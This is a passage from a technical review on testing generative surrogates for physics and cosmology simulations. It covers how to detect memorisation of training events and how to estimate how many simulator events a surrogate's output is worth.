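*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested a related ratio that compares a generated image's distance to its nearest training image with the distances among neighbouring training images. The ratio detected memorisation well, but only with settings tuned by hand for each model and dataset. The paper therefore recommends it for detecting copying but not for ranking models.

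### A recent application to generated network weights

*Generative Modeling of Weights* (CVPR 2026) applied the ranking test to models that generate the weights of neural networks. These models resemble surrogates for compute-heavy simulators because each training example is a network that someone first had to train. For three of these models, Hyper-Representations, G.pt and HyperDiffusion, Z was −13.6, −8.5 and −30.8 respectively, which indicates widespread copying.

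The score for HyperDiffusion is the lowest possible with the 606 held-out and 666 generated networks in the test. If every generated event is closer to the training set than every held-out event, U is zero and

Z = −√(3mn / (m + n + 1))

Once Z reaches this floor, it cannot show whether copying is getting better or worse. The researchers also trained HyperDiffusion on networks with randomly reset weights, which contain no pattern to learn, and Z was again −30.8. The average distance from a generated network to the nearest training network still varied, from 0.8 to 9.0, so the distances are worth reporting too.

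More training data helped G.pt, whose Z rose from −8.5 to +3.5 when its training set grew from 2.1 million to 20.4 million examples. But for Hyper-Representations, Z stayed at −13.6 with about eight times more data, and the generated networks remained much closer to the training networks than the training networks were to each other.

A fourth model, p-diff, was trained on closely related networks, all taken from consecutive steps of a single training run. The average distance from each to its nearest neighbour was 0.3. The generated networks were 5.4 from the nearest training network, so they looked new by this baseline. But independently trained networks were 43.1 from their nearest neighbours, which means all of p-diff's output lay in a tiny part of the space.

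### Choosing a test

| Test | Held-out events needed | Sensitivity to rare copying | Main source of false alarms | In many dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | None, but needed to rule out cancellation | Low | Mode collapse, which lowers the accuracy on training events | Misses partial copies |
| Ranking test (Meehan and colleagues) | 20 for full replay, 60,000 for 1% copies | Low, unless one examines the smallest distances | Output that varies too little | False alarms become more likely |
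| Training set or held-out set nearer | Some, ideally as many as training events | Low | Differences between the two sets | Largely unaffected by narrow output |
| Balls around training events (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | None | High if the copies come from few training events | Fine structure in the true distribution | Depends on estimating the number of independent dimensions |
| Authenticity (Alaa and colleagues) | None, but needed as a baseline | Low | Labels many fresh events as copies | Baseline changes with the dimension |
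| Memorisation ratio (Junike and colleagues) | None | High for close copies if ρ is small | Small samples | Baseline can be far too low |
| Nearest and second-nearest training event | None | High for close copies | Few independent dimensions | Few false alarms, but misses partial copies |

The choice of test depends mainly on how much computing time the simulator needs. For showers like CaloGAN's, Geant4 could produce 60,000 held-out events in about 30 processor hours, and that many events would be enough for the ranking test to detect copying in 1% of the output. It would also make sense to check whether the generated events are closer to the training set than to the held-out set, because a negative Z could come from output that varies too little.

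For hydrodynamical CAMELS runs, 60,000 held-out simulations would take 180 million processor hours, but 20 would take 60,000 hours. Those 20 could show whether a surrogate mostly reproduces its training set. To look for rarer copies, cosmologists could compare each generated sample's distances to its two nearest training examples, after making sure the training set contains no near-duplicates.

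## Can memorisation be detected without measuring distances?

Some methods that don't measure distances can detect copying that distance tests miss. A surrogate that has memorised its training events usually assigns them a higher probability density than fresh events, and retraining it on different events changes its output. A surrogate that replays a limited set of events also repeats itself, which can be noticeable without the training set.

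### Comparing training events with held-out events

If a model can evaluate its own density, the simplest check is

gap = (average log p_gen of the training events) − (average log p_gen of the held-out events)

For a surrogate that generalises, the gap is close to zero. How to compute it depends on the type of model:

- A normalising flow gives log p_gen exactly.
- A VAE gives a lower bound on it. Van den Burg and Williams get a closer estimate by importance sampling, a weighted average over many compressed lists for each event.
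- For diffusion and flow matching, the usual substitute is the difference between the training loss and the held-out loss. Some newer diffusion-type networks, such as those in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), learn the log density itself.
- A GAN has no density that one can evaluate, so this check is unavailable.

The denoising loss is a reasonable substitute because it limits how wrong the density can be. Let L(σ) be a network's average squared error on fresh events with noise σ, and L*(σ) the smallest error any denoiser could achieve. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show that

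KL ≤ ∫ [L(σ) − L*(σ)] σ^(−3) dσ

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_data/p_gen) over simulator events. Over the same proportional range of noise, an excess error near σ = 0.1 counts a hundred times as much as one near σ = 1. It is therefore best to compare the losses at each noise level, since a single average can hide a gap at low noise, where copying arises.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoising networks on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces and compared their errors on training images and new images. Networks trained on 1 or 10 photographs denoised their training images very well and new images badly. With 100,000 photographs, the two errors were practically equal at every noise level.

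The gap between the generated images' Fréchet inception distances to the training images and to the test images does not detect memorisation. Marion and Wu found that the two distances stayed nearly equal even after the model had begun to copy. The gap between training and test loss does respond to memorisation, but it can open before any copies appear.

### How a small gap can hide strong memorisation

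The gap in log density between training and held-out events can be very sensitive to rare copies. Suppose events are Gaussian with 20 independent dimensions, and 1% of a surrogate's output consists of copies of its 100,000 training events, blurred by 1% of the true standard deviation. The rest follows the true distribution exactly. The log density is then about 86 higher at a typical training event than at a held-out one. Log densities of held-out events vary by only about 3, so a handful of these events would be enough to detect the copying. The ranking test needs about 60,000 held-out events to detect the same share of copies.

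Suppose instead that all the copies come from ten of the training events. The log density at those ten is about 95 too high, which raises the average over the 100,000 training events by less than 0.01. The average over 1,000 held-out events has a chance error of about 0.1, so the gap between the two averages would go unnoticed, although the surrogate copies as often as before.

In this example, a histogram of log densities would still show the ten events as outliers. Real memorised events can be harder to spot, because training on an unusual event may raise its density to an ordinary value. To find such events, one has to know what density they would have had if the model had not been trained on them.

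### Leaving one event out

Van den Burg and Williams measure this with a leave-one-out score. For training event x_i in training set D, it is

M_i = log P(x_i | D) − log P(x_i | D without x_i)

P is the model's density averaged over several training runs, since training is partly random. A score of 0 means that including the event does not change the density there, and a score of 10 means that including it multiplies the density by about 22,000.

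The score is easy to calculate for the kernel density estimate with ten training values. The table compares a value from the crowded middle with the isolated value at the edge, and shows the change in density in brackets.

| Training value | Score at h = 0.15 | Score at h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 (1.9 times) | 0.15 (1.2 times) |
| 1.9 | 14 (1.4 million times) | 1.3 (3.5 times) |

A high score means that the model would generate hardly anything near an event if it had been trained without that event. It does not mean that the model copies the event especially often, because a kernel density estimate draws a tenth of its output from each of the ten values, whatever their scores.

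Computing the exact score for 100,000 events would require at least 100,001 training runs. Van den Burg and Williams instead divide the training set at random into ten parts and train ten models, each leaving out a different part. They do this for ten different divisions, giving 100 models. Each event is therefore left out of the training data for ten models and included for the other 90, and the score compares the average density that the two groups assign to it.

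They applied the method to VAEs trained on three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97, and many of the most memorised images looked unremarkable. On photographs of faces, they examined the 5% of images with the highest scores. More than half of these had log densities within the central 90% of the whole collection, so their densities alone would not have identified them.

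A VAE trained on handwritten digits at a low learning rate showed no gap between its training and test losses. Yet one image had a memorisation score of about 80, because its log density was −178 under models that had not trained on it and −97 under models that had. The latter is about average for images of the same digit. At a higher learning rate, high scores appeared before the training and test losses separated.

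This score did not correlate strongly with the nearest-neighbour ratios described earlier, so it measures something they do not. It needs no measure of distance, but there is no general threshold for a high value. Van den Burg and Williams recommend comparing scores only between models trained on the same data.

Related events, such as neighbouring slices of one simulated cube, would also distort the score. Leaving out one slice changes little because its neighbour stays in the training set, so both get low scores even if the surrogate copies them. As with held-out sets, the solution is to leave out whole simulations.

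### Training on separate halves

A cheaper way to test how much a surrogate depends on its particular training events is to train it twice:

1. Divide the training set into two halves with no related events in common.
2. Train the same kind of network on each half.
3. Give both networks the same starting noise and generate events with a deterministic sampler.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other and with the nearest training events.

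Two surrogates trained on separate halves of the data will produce different outputs if they copy their training events, because the halves have no events in common. If the outputs agree and neither resembles a training event, they must reflect something that both halves share.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on face images of 80 by 80 pixels, after removing near-duplicates. They trained networks with 7.6 million parameters on pairs of separate subsets.

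| Photographs in each subset | Output of the two networks from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of different training images |
| 1,000 | Distorted versions of different training images |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new images |

Even with 100,000 photographs, some pairs split partway through sampling and ended as different faces. The number of photographs needed also depends on the data and the network. For a smaller network, 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels per subset were enough.

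The subsets have to be separate, because models trained on the same images can produce matching outputs whether or not they have memorised them. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared different diffusion models trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, counting two outputs as matching if a copy-detection network gave them a similarity above 0.6. Among seven types of model trained on the full collection, every pair matched on at least about 70% of outputs. Models that had memorised the same very small subset also produced matching outputs.

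Zhang and colleagues also tested a case where they knew the true distribution. They generated 50,000 images with one trained model and used them to train another. When both models started from the same noise, 80% of their outputs matched. This is an easy case, however, because a network of the same design produced the true distribution, so the second model was capable of representing it.

### Why agreement does not mean the surrogate is right

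For a given starting noise, write the output of each network as the ideal output, plus an error that both networks share, plus an error caused by its own half of the data:

A = ideal + shared error + a

B = ideal + shared error + b

The difference A − B is a − b because the shared error cancels, so the test does not measure bias. If a and b are independent and average to zero, the mean squared difference is twice the variance due to the choice of training events.

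Kadkhodaie and colleagues demonstrate such a bias by shuffling the pixels of face images, using the same random rearrangement for every image. Shuffling loses no information, so the best possible denoiser is as accurate as for normal faces. Their network did much worse because it relies on neighbouring pixels being related. Two networks trained on separate halves of such data could agree with each other and still share this error. A surrogate for an irregular calorimeter could have a similar problem if neighbouring positions in its input do not correspond to neighbouring cells.

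Later work found that much of the agreement has a simple cause. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, analyse a diffusion model whose denoiser is linear. It can learn only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its training set, and its output is approximately

x = μ + Σ^½ z

where z is the starting noise rescaled to standard deviation 1. Two large halves have nearly the same mean and covariance, so two such models produce nearly the same output. Deep networks trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces agreed with each other, and their output also resembled the linear model's. When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the data so that the halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

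A cosmological surrogate that generated only Gaussian maps with the right power spectrum would therefore pass the test almost perfectly, even though its maps lacked the filaments of real cosmic structure. A stricter test would subtract the linear prediction from both outputs and compare the remainders.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the halves from 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on up to 1,000 faces mostly copied them. With 3,000, each network's output was no closer to its own half than to the other, so copying had stopped, but the faces were too smooth and too similar to the average face. This error had disappeared by 30,000. Both networks make this error, so comparing them would not reveal it, but comparing the variance of generated and held-out events at each length scale would.

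### Limits of the test for surrogates

The test does not carry over directly to GANs and VAEs. Wang and colleagues point out that rotating the random numbers that enter a GAN changes which numbers produce which event but leaves p_gen the same. Two perfect GANs can therefore turn the same numbers into completely different events. Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between GANs or between VAEs and concluded that the models had not captured the true distribution, but disagreement alone does not show that. For models with a density, comparing the log densities that the two models give to the same held-out events avoids the problem.

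A failed test is also hard to interpret when data are scarce, because each network is trained on only half the events. Both networks might copy their training data even though a surrogate trained on the full set would not. With 64 cosmological simulations, each half would contain 32. Pan and Kern used one training set for each configuration they tested, so their results do not show how much the generated maps depend on the choice of simulations.

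### Counting repeats

The birthday-paradox test needs only the surrogate's output. It takes its name from the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a surrogate draws uniformly from N stored events, the chance that a batch of m contains a repeat is about

1 − exp(−m² / 2N)

The probability that a batch of m generated events contains at least one repeated pair reaches one half at m = 1.18 √N, where N is the number of training events the surrogate replays. If N is 100,000, this takes a batch of about 370. A batch of 1,000 contains about five repeated pairs on average, and at least one 99% of the time.

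The number of repeated pairs, r, also gives an estimate of N. *Efficient Fidelity Estimation with Few Local Pauli Measurements* (2025), a paper on quantum measurements, uses

N ≈ m² / 2r

If 2,000 generated showers contain 20 repeated pairs, N is about 100,000, with an uncertainty of roughly 22%. An estimate close to n_train would strongly suggest replay.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduced the test for image generators. These models seldom produce exactly the same image twice, so a computer selected the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and the researchers judged by eye whether any were duplicates. The test therefore still needs a measure of similarity, but only between generated events.

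When a common type of GAN was trained on about 200,000 faces, batches of 400 generated faces contained duplicates at least half the time. Arora and Zhang estimated that the GAN could produce at most 400², or 160,000, distinct faces (the formula above gives about 115,000). A more diverse GAN needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often. The duplicated faces did not match any training images, so the GANs produced a limited number of distinct faces without having memorised the training set. Replay, mode collapse and the false clusters described earlier can all cause repeats, so one has to look for the repeated events in the training set to tell whether they are replayed.

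The test becomes less reliable when some events are much more common than others. Arora and Zhang give the example of a model that produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise extremely varied. A batch of 20 would probably contain a repeat, which would wrongly suggest that the model can produce very few distinct images. The test actually estimates an effective number of distinct events, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each one.

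In physics, the simulator itself can produce near-duplicates, for example among sparse pion showers. Counting them in a Geant4 batch of the same size as the generated one shows how many to expect.

If only a share c of the output replays N training events uniformly and the rest is new, the batch must be 1/c times larger than if all of it were replayed. For c = 1% and N = 100,000, a 50% chance of at least one repeat requires about 37,000 generated events, and a 95% chance requires about 77,000. CaloGAN could produce these in about a second on a graphics processor. Finding the repeats would require comparing up to three billion pairs, but only the baseline would need new simulation. Finding none would not prove that the surrogate generalises, because its copies might be too blurred to recognise, or it might return each training event only once.

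### Which test to use

| Test | Extra trainings | Best at finding | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or likelihood gap | None | Memorisation spread over the training set | A few strongly memorised events |
| Birthday paradox | None | Replay of a limited set of events | Blurred or partial copies |
| Separate halves | 2 | Dependence on the particular training sample | Errors that both networks share |
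| Leave-one-out score | 100 in the experiments above | Individual memorised events | Events with close relatives in the training set |

A physicist who has one trained surrogate and cannot retrain it should first check the gap between training and held-out loss, then use the birthday-paradox test, which counts repeats among generated samples. If the surrogate came from another group without its training file, only the second test is possible.

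Retraining can show which events the surrogate depends on. If one training takes a day on a graphics processor, the test with separate halves takes about two days and the full leave-one-out procedure about a hundred. A single division into ten parts would take only ten days and still give every event a score, though a noisier one. That may be worthwhile when a search for new particles depends on a few rare events.

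The main advantage of both retraining tests for cosmologists is that they need no new simulations. A hundred days on one graphics processor is 2,400 hours, fewer than the 3,000 processor hours that a single hydrodynamical CAMELS run takes, although an hour on a graphics processor costs more.

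## Can a surrogate be worth more events than it was trained on?

For some quantities, a surrogate can be worth more events than it was trained on, if its assumptions about the distribution are true. The case for surrogates usually depends on this gain. If a million generated showers described the detector no better than the 100,000 Geant4 showers in the training set, a physicist could just use the training set.

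### What n_equiv and G measure

Suppose a physicist wants to know what share of events falls in some region, such as showers that leave most of their energy in the first calorimeter layer. If the simulator's true share is I, the share observed among n independent simulator events has an average squared error of I(1 − I)/n.

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, split the average squared error of n_gen generated events into two parts:

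I(1 − I)/n_gen + σ²_model

The statistical part shrinks as the surrogate generates more events. The model part, σ²_model, is the squared difference between the surrogate's own share and the true one, and more output does not reduce it. The equivalent sample size, n_equiv, is the number of simulator events that would have a statistical error of the same size:

I(1 − I)/n_equiv = σ²_model

The amplification factor is G = n_equiv/n_train, which is the squared ratio of the training set's error to the surrogate's. If the training set is typically wrong by 0.1 percentage points and the surrogate by 0.05, then G = 4.

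A surrogate that replays its training events at random has exactly the same shares as the training set, including their chance errors, so G = 1. A G clearly above 1 therefore rules out pure replay, but not partial copying. If a fraction c of the output is replayed events and the rest follows the true distribution perfectly, the surrogate's error is c times the training set's, and G = 1/c². Such a surrogate would have G = 4 if half its output were copied.

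A surrogate that copies nothing can have a G far below 1 because it is inaccurate. Suppose 10% of true events fall in the region, and a surrogate trained on 100,000 events puts 10.2% of its output there. Then n_equiv = 0.09/0.002² = 22,500, and G is about 0.2. Bahl and colleagues trained three surrogates on about 500,000 simulated top-quark-pair collisions. They compared the output with about 8 million held-out events, using a measure that responds to any difference between the distributions. Each surrogate was worth at most about a tenth of its training set, so replaying the training events would have scored better.

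### A mean fitted to 1,000 events

Bahl and colleagues also give an example with a large gain that is simple enough to work out by hand. The true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Instead of a neural network, they use a Gaussian with its standard deviation fixed at 1, and estimate only its mean from 1,000 training events. They then estimate the share of events between 0 and 0.5.

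The true share is 19%, so I(1 − I) = 0.155. The fitted mean is typically wrong by 1/√1000, or about 0.032. Shifting the Gaussian by a small distance δ changes the share by only 0.047δ, because what the interval gains at one end nearly cancels what it loses at the other. The model error is therefore about 0.0015, and

n_equiv = 0.155/0.0015² ≈ 70,000

This gives G ≈ 70, which Bahl and colleagues confirmed by averaging 50 simulated experiments. Estimating the share by counting the 1,000 training events would give an error of 1.2 percentage points, while the fitted Gaussian gives an error of 0.15 percentage points.

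The same fitted Gaussian has a very different G for other quantities:

| Quantity estimated | G |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Share above 0 | 1.6 |
| Share between 0 and 0.5 | 70 |
| Share between −0.5 and 0.5 | about 2,500 |

The mean gains nothing because the model's mean comes from the training events. The share of events between −0.5 and 0.5 gains most because it hardly changes when the Gaussian shifts slightly to either side. A single G for a surrogate therefore means little without the quantity it refers to.

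The whole gain comes from assuming the right form. If the true standard deviation were 1.1, the model would overestimate the share between 0 and 0.5 by 1.6 percentage points, and n_equiv would drop to about 550. More training events would not help, since they improve only the estimate of the mean. With 100,000 of them, n_equiv would still be about 550 and G would be 0.0055.

### GANs trained on 100 points

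Neural networks assume much less than a fixed formula does. In *GANplifying Event Samples*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can still be worth more events than it was trained on. They trained a GAN on 100 points drawn from a distribution with two equal Gaussian peaks. To discourage overfitting, they added noise to the training points and randomly switched off half the nodes in most layers of the generator and discriminator.

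They divided the axis into 10, 20 or 50 intervals that each hold the same share of the true distribution, and averaged the squared errors of the estimated shares. For comparison, they fitted the correct formula, two Gaussians with five unknown parameters, to the same 100 points. They repeated everything with 100 independent training sets.

| Number of intervals | Points the fit was worth | Points the GAN was worth |
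|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 150 |
| 20 | 500 | just under 300 |
| 50 | nearly 1,000 | 500 |

The value for 20 intervals comes from the lecture notes by Plehn and colleagues. In their example, the GAN's first 100 generated points were worth as much as the 100 training points. The next 900 added only as much as another 100 true points would have, and generating more than about 10,000 brought no further improvement.

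The gain grows with the number of intervals because the training set gives a less accurate estimate of each interval's share. With 50 intervals, each holds two training points on average, so its observed share is typically wrong by about 70%. The GAN produces a smooth curve, which in effect averages over neighbouring intervals.

Butter and colleagues then tested distributions in more dimensions. For a ring in two dimensions, again with 100 training points, G was about 4 for the radius, below 2 for the angle and slightly above 3 for a grid of 49 cells. For a spherical shell in five dimensions, with 500 training points, G was close to 4 for 243 cells and about 25 for 7,776 cells. The training set is a very weak baseline for the value of 25, because about 94% of the 7,776 cells contain no training point.

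The GAN improved on its training set most where points were dense. Bahl and colleagues later trained a different network on similar rings and found that G was below 1 in the outermost 5% of the distribution in two dimensions, and close to 0 in four. The training events therefore described that region better than the network did.

### Photon showers

Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022), in *Calomplification*, repeated the test on calorimeter showers. They simulated 268,000 showers from 50 GeV photons in Geant4 and reduced each to an image of 10 by 10 pixels. They trained a combined VAE and GAN on only 1,000 of these showers and used 218,000 others to stand in for the true distribution.

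They generated a million showers and compared distributions of the total energy, the highest pixel energy, the energy per pixel and the position of the shower's centre. As before, they used intervals that each held an equal share of the true distribution, but this time they measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

With only a few intervals, the surrogate was no better than its 1,000 training showers. Bieringer and colleagues note that the network does not improve overall properties such as the mean, which matches the first row of the fitted Gaussian's table. With many intervals, the surrogate matched at least 50,000 Geant4 showers for the energies, a G of about 50. For the shower's centre, G was somewhat lower but above 10. The surrogate also described these distributions better than kernel density estimates and histograms fitted to the same 1,000 showers.

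These factors apply only to the quantities tested. The surrogate produced too few pixels below 5 MeV, so its number of active pixels was visibly wrong. Bieringer and colleagues left these pixels out of the energy-per-pixel comparison and did not calculate G for the number of active pixels, where it would probably have been much lower. The showers were also unusually simple, with a single energy and 100 pixels.

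### Can generated events contain new information?

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that physicists cannot learn anything from generated events that they could not learn from the training events. Suppose physicists simulate top-quark events with the mass set to 173 GeV, and by chance the training set fits a mass of 175 GeV equally well. A surrogate trained on these events has no access to the mass that the physicists entered, so generating more events will not reduce the ambiguity.

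The general argument follows the chain from a physical parameter θ to the training events, then to the surrogate and finally to the generated events:

P(training, surrogate, generated | θ) = P(training | θ) × P(surrogate | training) × P(generated | surrogate)

To decide between two values of θ, we compare this probability at each. The last two factors do not contain θ, so they cancel, and only the training events affect the comparison.

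Matchev and colleagues prove that a surrogate's events cannot be worth more than the events it was trained on, provided two assumptions hold. The surrogate must replace the whole chain of simulation, and the physicists must be free to analyse the data in any way they like. Training a surrogate and drawing events from it is itself one way to analyse the training events, so the best possible analysis of those events is at least as good.

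The usual reply is that the network adds the knowledge that physical distributions are smooth. Plehn and colleagues compare this to fitting a curve to a few points and then drawing many points from it, which nobody objects to. Smoothness explains the measured gains, but the theorem still holds because the best possible analysis would assume smoothness too. Matchev and colleagues add that many smooth curves usually fit the same data, and nothing guarantees that the network learns the right one.

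Diefenbacher and colleagues give a stronger reply, arguing that surrogates are useful because physicists have no perfect method for analysing real collisions. They accept that fitting a parabola to a surrogate's output is no better than fitting it to the ten training points directly. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, a physicist who knew the formula could calculate the share between 0 and 0.5 from the fitted mean and get the 70-fold gain without generating any events, but one who only counts events in bins would need the surrogate.

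Matchev and colleagues concede that a poor analysis can gain. Their example is an analysis that throws away half of its simulated events for no reason. A surrogate trained on all the events could make up for this, with a G of 2. But they doubt that such gains are of practical use, for two reasons:

- Many analyses already smooth or interpolate their simulated data. Given a surrogate's output, they would interpolate an interpolation, which adds nothing and gives wrong results if they ignore the surrogate's uncertainty.
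- An experiment has to state its uncertainty, so it must know G in advance. Both demonstrations measured G against the true distribution or a huge simulated sample, which nobody has when a surrogate is really needed.

The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how close real analyses come to the optimum, which varies between analyses. An analysis that compares histograms can benefit from amplification, while one that already fits a good formula to the simulated events should gain little or nothing. The need to know G in advance was a fair criticism in 2021, but Bahl and colleagues have since proposed ways to estimate it without a large held-out set.

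The theorem also does not cover most shower surrogates, because they replace only the detector simulation. An experiment may have a million simulated collisions but only enough computing time to run 100,000 of them through Geant4. A surrogate trained on those 100,000 can supply the detector's response to the other 900,000. Without that response, few analyses could use them. Matchev and colleagues consider this use legitimate as long as the detector simulation is not the main source of uncertainty. They exclude studies of rare detector effects, such as mistaking one kind of particle for another, because the training events contain too few examples.

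### Trading resolution for statistics

Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, derive a limit from how histograms work. A histogram mostly shows chance fluctuations if it has too many bins and hides the shape of the distribution if it has too few. For n events spread evenly over a range, they write the number of bins as n^(1/M) and argue that M should lie between 2 and 3.

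The finest histogram that 2,000 training events support has M = 2 and √2000, or about 45, bins. Watts and Crow assume that no surrogate can learn finer detail than this, so its output has to stay in the same 45 bins. As the surrogate generates more events, M rises, and it reaches 3 when the number of events is 45³, or about 89,000. In general,

2 log(n_gen)/log(n_train) ≤ 3

which means that a surrogate can usefully generate at most √n_train times as many events as it was trained on. (The paper's abstract prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its derivation and examples use this form.) For 2,000 training events, the limit is a factor of about 45.

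Generating more events than the surrogate was trained on does not improve the resolution. For a Gaussian distribution, 2,000 training events support bins about 0.09 standard deviations wide. 89,000 simulator events would support bins of 0.013, but 89,000 events from a surrogate trained on the 2,000 are still limited to 0.09. Training a second surrogate on the output of the first does not avoid this limit, because the resolution still depends on the original training set.

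This limit does not show that a surrogate's output is worth that many events. Watts and Crow count generated events, while n_equiv measures how accurate they are. They tested the formula with a program that makes up to 2,000 copies of each of 2,000 training events and moves each copy at random within its bin. For a Gaussian, the output drifted steadily away from simulator events once there were more than about 45 copies, as the formula predicts. But copying multiplies the number of events in every bin by the same factor and leaves the relative errors unchanged, so G is 1 for the share in any bin, however many copies the program makes. Watts and Crow noticed this problem when they fitted the true formula to a skewed distribution amplified 45-fold in this way. The mismatch per degree of freedom was 14, compared with 1.1 for simulated events; a good fit gives about 1.

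√n_train is also not a strict maximum for G. For 1,000 training events, √n_train is about 32, but Bieringer and colleagues measured values of G up to 50, and the fitted Gaussian reached 70. Diefenbacher and colleagues interpret the limit as applying to models without inductive bias. It is best treated as a rule of thumb for how far to trust a surrogate when little else is known about it.

### When amplification is acceptable

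Diefenbacher and colleagues, two of whom also worked on both demonstrations, accept amplification under two conditions:

- The true distribution is as smooth as the network assumes.
- It has no important features that the training events fail to show.

Physicists can make the assumptions safer by building known properties of the distribution, such as symmetries, into the network. But if the network is too simple for its distribution, like the Gaussian with the wrong standard deviation, n_equiv has a ceiling that more training events cannot raise. Diefenbacher and colleagues add that nobody has yet studied amplification in surrogates that take an input. This is a serious gap, since most shower surrogates take at least the particle's energy.

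Simulations can meet both conditions because physicists wrote the simulator and know what went into it. Measured data cannot meet them, because experiments look for features nobody has seen before. Matchev and colleagues had raised measured data as a challenge, arguing that anyone who trusts a surrogate to multiply simulated events should also consider multiplying the collisions recorded at the LHC. Diefenbacher and colleagues reject that step because recorded collisions probably contain unknown features.

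Suppose an experiment records 100,000 collisions and expects 400 of them in a narrow range of masses, but finds 420. Chance typically changes this number by about 20, so the excess is not significant. A surrogate that reproduced the excess in ten million generated collisions would put 42,000 in the range instead of 40,000. If physicists treated these collisions as real data, the excess would be ten standard deviations, far more than they require to announce a new particle. But if the original excess did come from a new particle, a surrogate that smoothed it away would generate ten million collisions with no trace of the particle.

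## How can a surrogate's worth be estimated without a large held-out set?

Two methods estimate a surrogate's equivalent sample size, n_equiv, using little more than the surrogate and its training set. One measures how much several trained networks disagree, and the other compares the surrogate with the training events in a statistical test. Both gave useful estimates in trials on simple distributions. But unless physicists take precautions, a surrogate that has memorised its training set can score extremely well on either.

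A surrogate can be compared directly with held-out events, but this takes more events than the surrogate is equivalent to. Suppose a surrogate trained on 100,000 showers has an amplification factor G = n_equiv/n_train of 10, so it describes some region as well as a million Geant4 showers would. A held-out set of a million showers would have a statistical error as large as the surrogate's own error, so measuring G reliably would take several million showers, which could be used instead of the surrogate.

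### The averaging method

Bahl and colleagues propose both methods. Their averaging method estimates the error in the share of events that falls in a chosen region, such as a range of masses. The true share is unknown, so they measure how much the share varies between networks that training could equally well have produced.

Such networks usually come from one of two sources. An ensemble consists of networks with the same design that start training from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each weight, usually a Gaussian with a learned mean and width, and every draw from these distributions gives a slightly different network. The calculation is the same for both:

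1. Generate n_gen events from each network and find the share in the region.
2. Calculate the average share, I, and the variance of the share across the networks.
3. Subtract I(1 − I)/n_gen, the variance due to generating only a finite number of events. The remainder is the model error, σ²_model.
4. Calculate n_equiv = I(1 − I)/σ²_model.

Suppose each network generates a million events, and the share in the region averages 10% with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The variance is 2.5 × 10^−7, of which 0.9 × 10^−7 comes from the finite number of events. The remaining 1.6 × 10^−7 gives an n_equiv of about 560,000. If the training set had 100,000 events, G would be 5.6.

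The precision of this result depends heavily on the number of networks. A variance calculated from ten networks is uncertain by about 47%, so G could easily be between 3 and 21. With 50 networks, the range narrows to between 4 and 8. The subtraction can even leave a negative variance by chance, and Bahl and colleagues omit such points from their plots. Generating more events per network makes the subtracted part smaller.

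### Errors that every network shares

The spread between networks reflects only what differs between them. As Diefenbacher and colleagues explain, an ensemble trained repeatedly on the same events shows only how much the random starting weights matter. For the spread to include chance differences between the training set and the true distribution, each network needs its own bootstrap sample (n_train events drawn at random with replacement from the training set). Even then, the spread does not include errors caused by an unsuitable architecture, because every network makes them.

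Memorisation greatly increases the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. If ten networks all replay the same 100,000 showers, they put the same share in the region, apart from sampling noise, so the estimated model error is about zero and n_equiv is practically infinite, although the true G is 1. If each network replays its own bootstrap sample, the shares have variance I(1 − I)/n_train and the method correctly gives G = 1. Bootstrap samples are therefore essential whenever the networks might have copied their training events.

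A Bayesian neural network should in theory account for the limited training data without bootstrapping, but in practice its distribution over weights is approximate. Bahl and colleagues warn that the estimated G can be too optimistic when the training set is very small. They suggest checking how much the estimate changes with the prior, the distribution of weights assumed before training.

They tested the method in two and four dimensions on points around a ring, whose radius had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They divided the ring by radius into 20 regions that each hold 5% of the true distribution, and used a Bayesian network to estimate G. In the second region from the centre, the estimates matched the true values of about 2.6 in two dimensions and 1.9 in four.

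Combining all the regions except the innermost and outermost gave a G of about 7 in two dimensions, again close to the true value. In four dimensions, the estimate was 2.8, but the true value was about 1.3. Since G depends on the inverse square of the error, the network's error estimate was about a third too small. The method did correctly predict the low G in the outermost region, so physicists can use it to identify where a surrogate is worse than its training set.

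### The differential method

The averaging method only counts how many events fall in a region, so it cannot detect errors in how they are arranged inside it. The differential method compares individual events instead:

1. Train a classifier to separate generated events from training events, and use its output to reduce each event to a single number.
2. Calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two sets of numbers.
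3. Generate more events until the distance stops falling, and call the final value D.
4. Find the number of true events that would have an expected distance of D from the training set.

Bahl and colleagues chose the KS test because its expected distance for two samples from the same distribution is known for large samples, whatever that distribution is. Solving the formula for this distance gives

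n_equiv = n_train / [n_train (D/0.869)² − 1]

The table shows the values of D that correspond to different amplification factors for a training set of 100,000 events.

| Amplification factor G | Expected KS distance D |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0276 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.0028 |
| Unlimited | 0.0027 |

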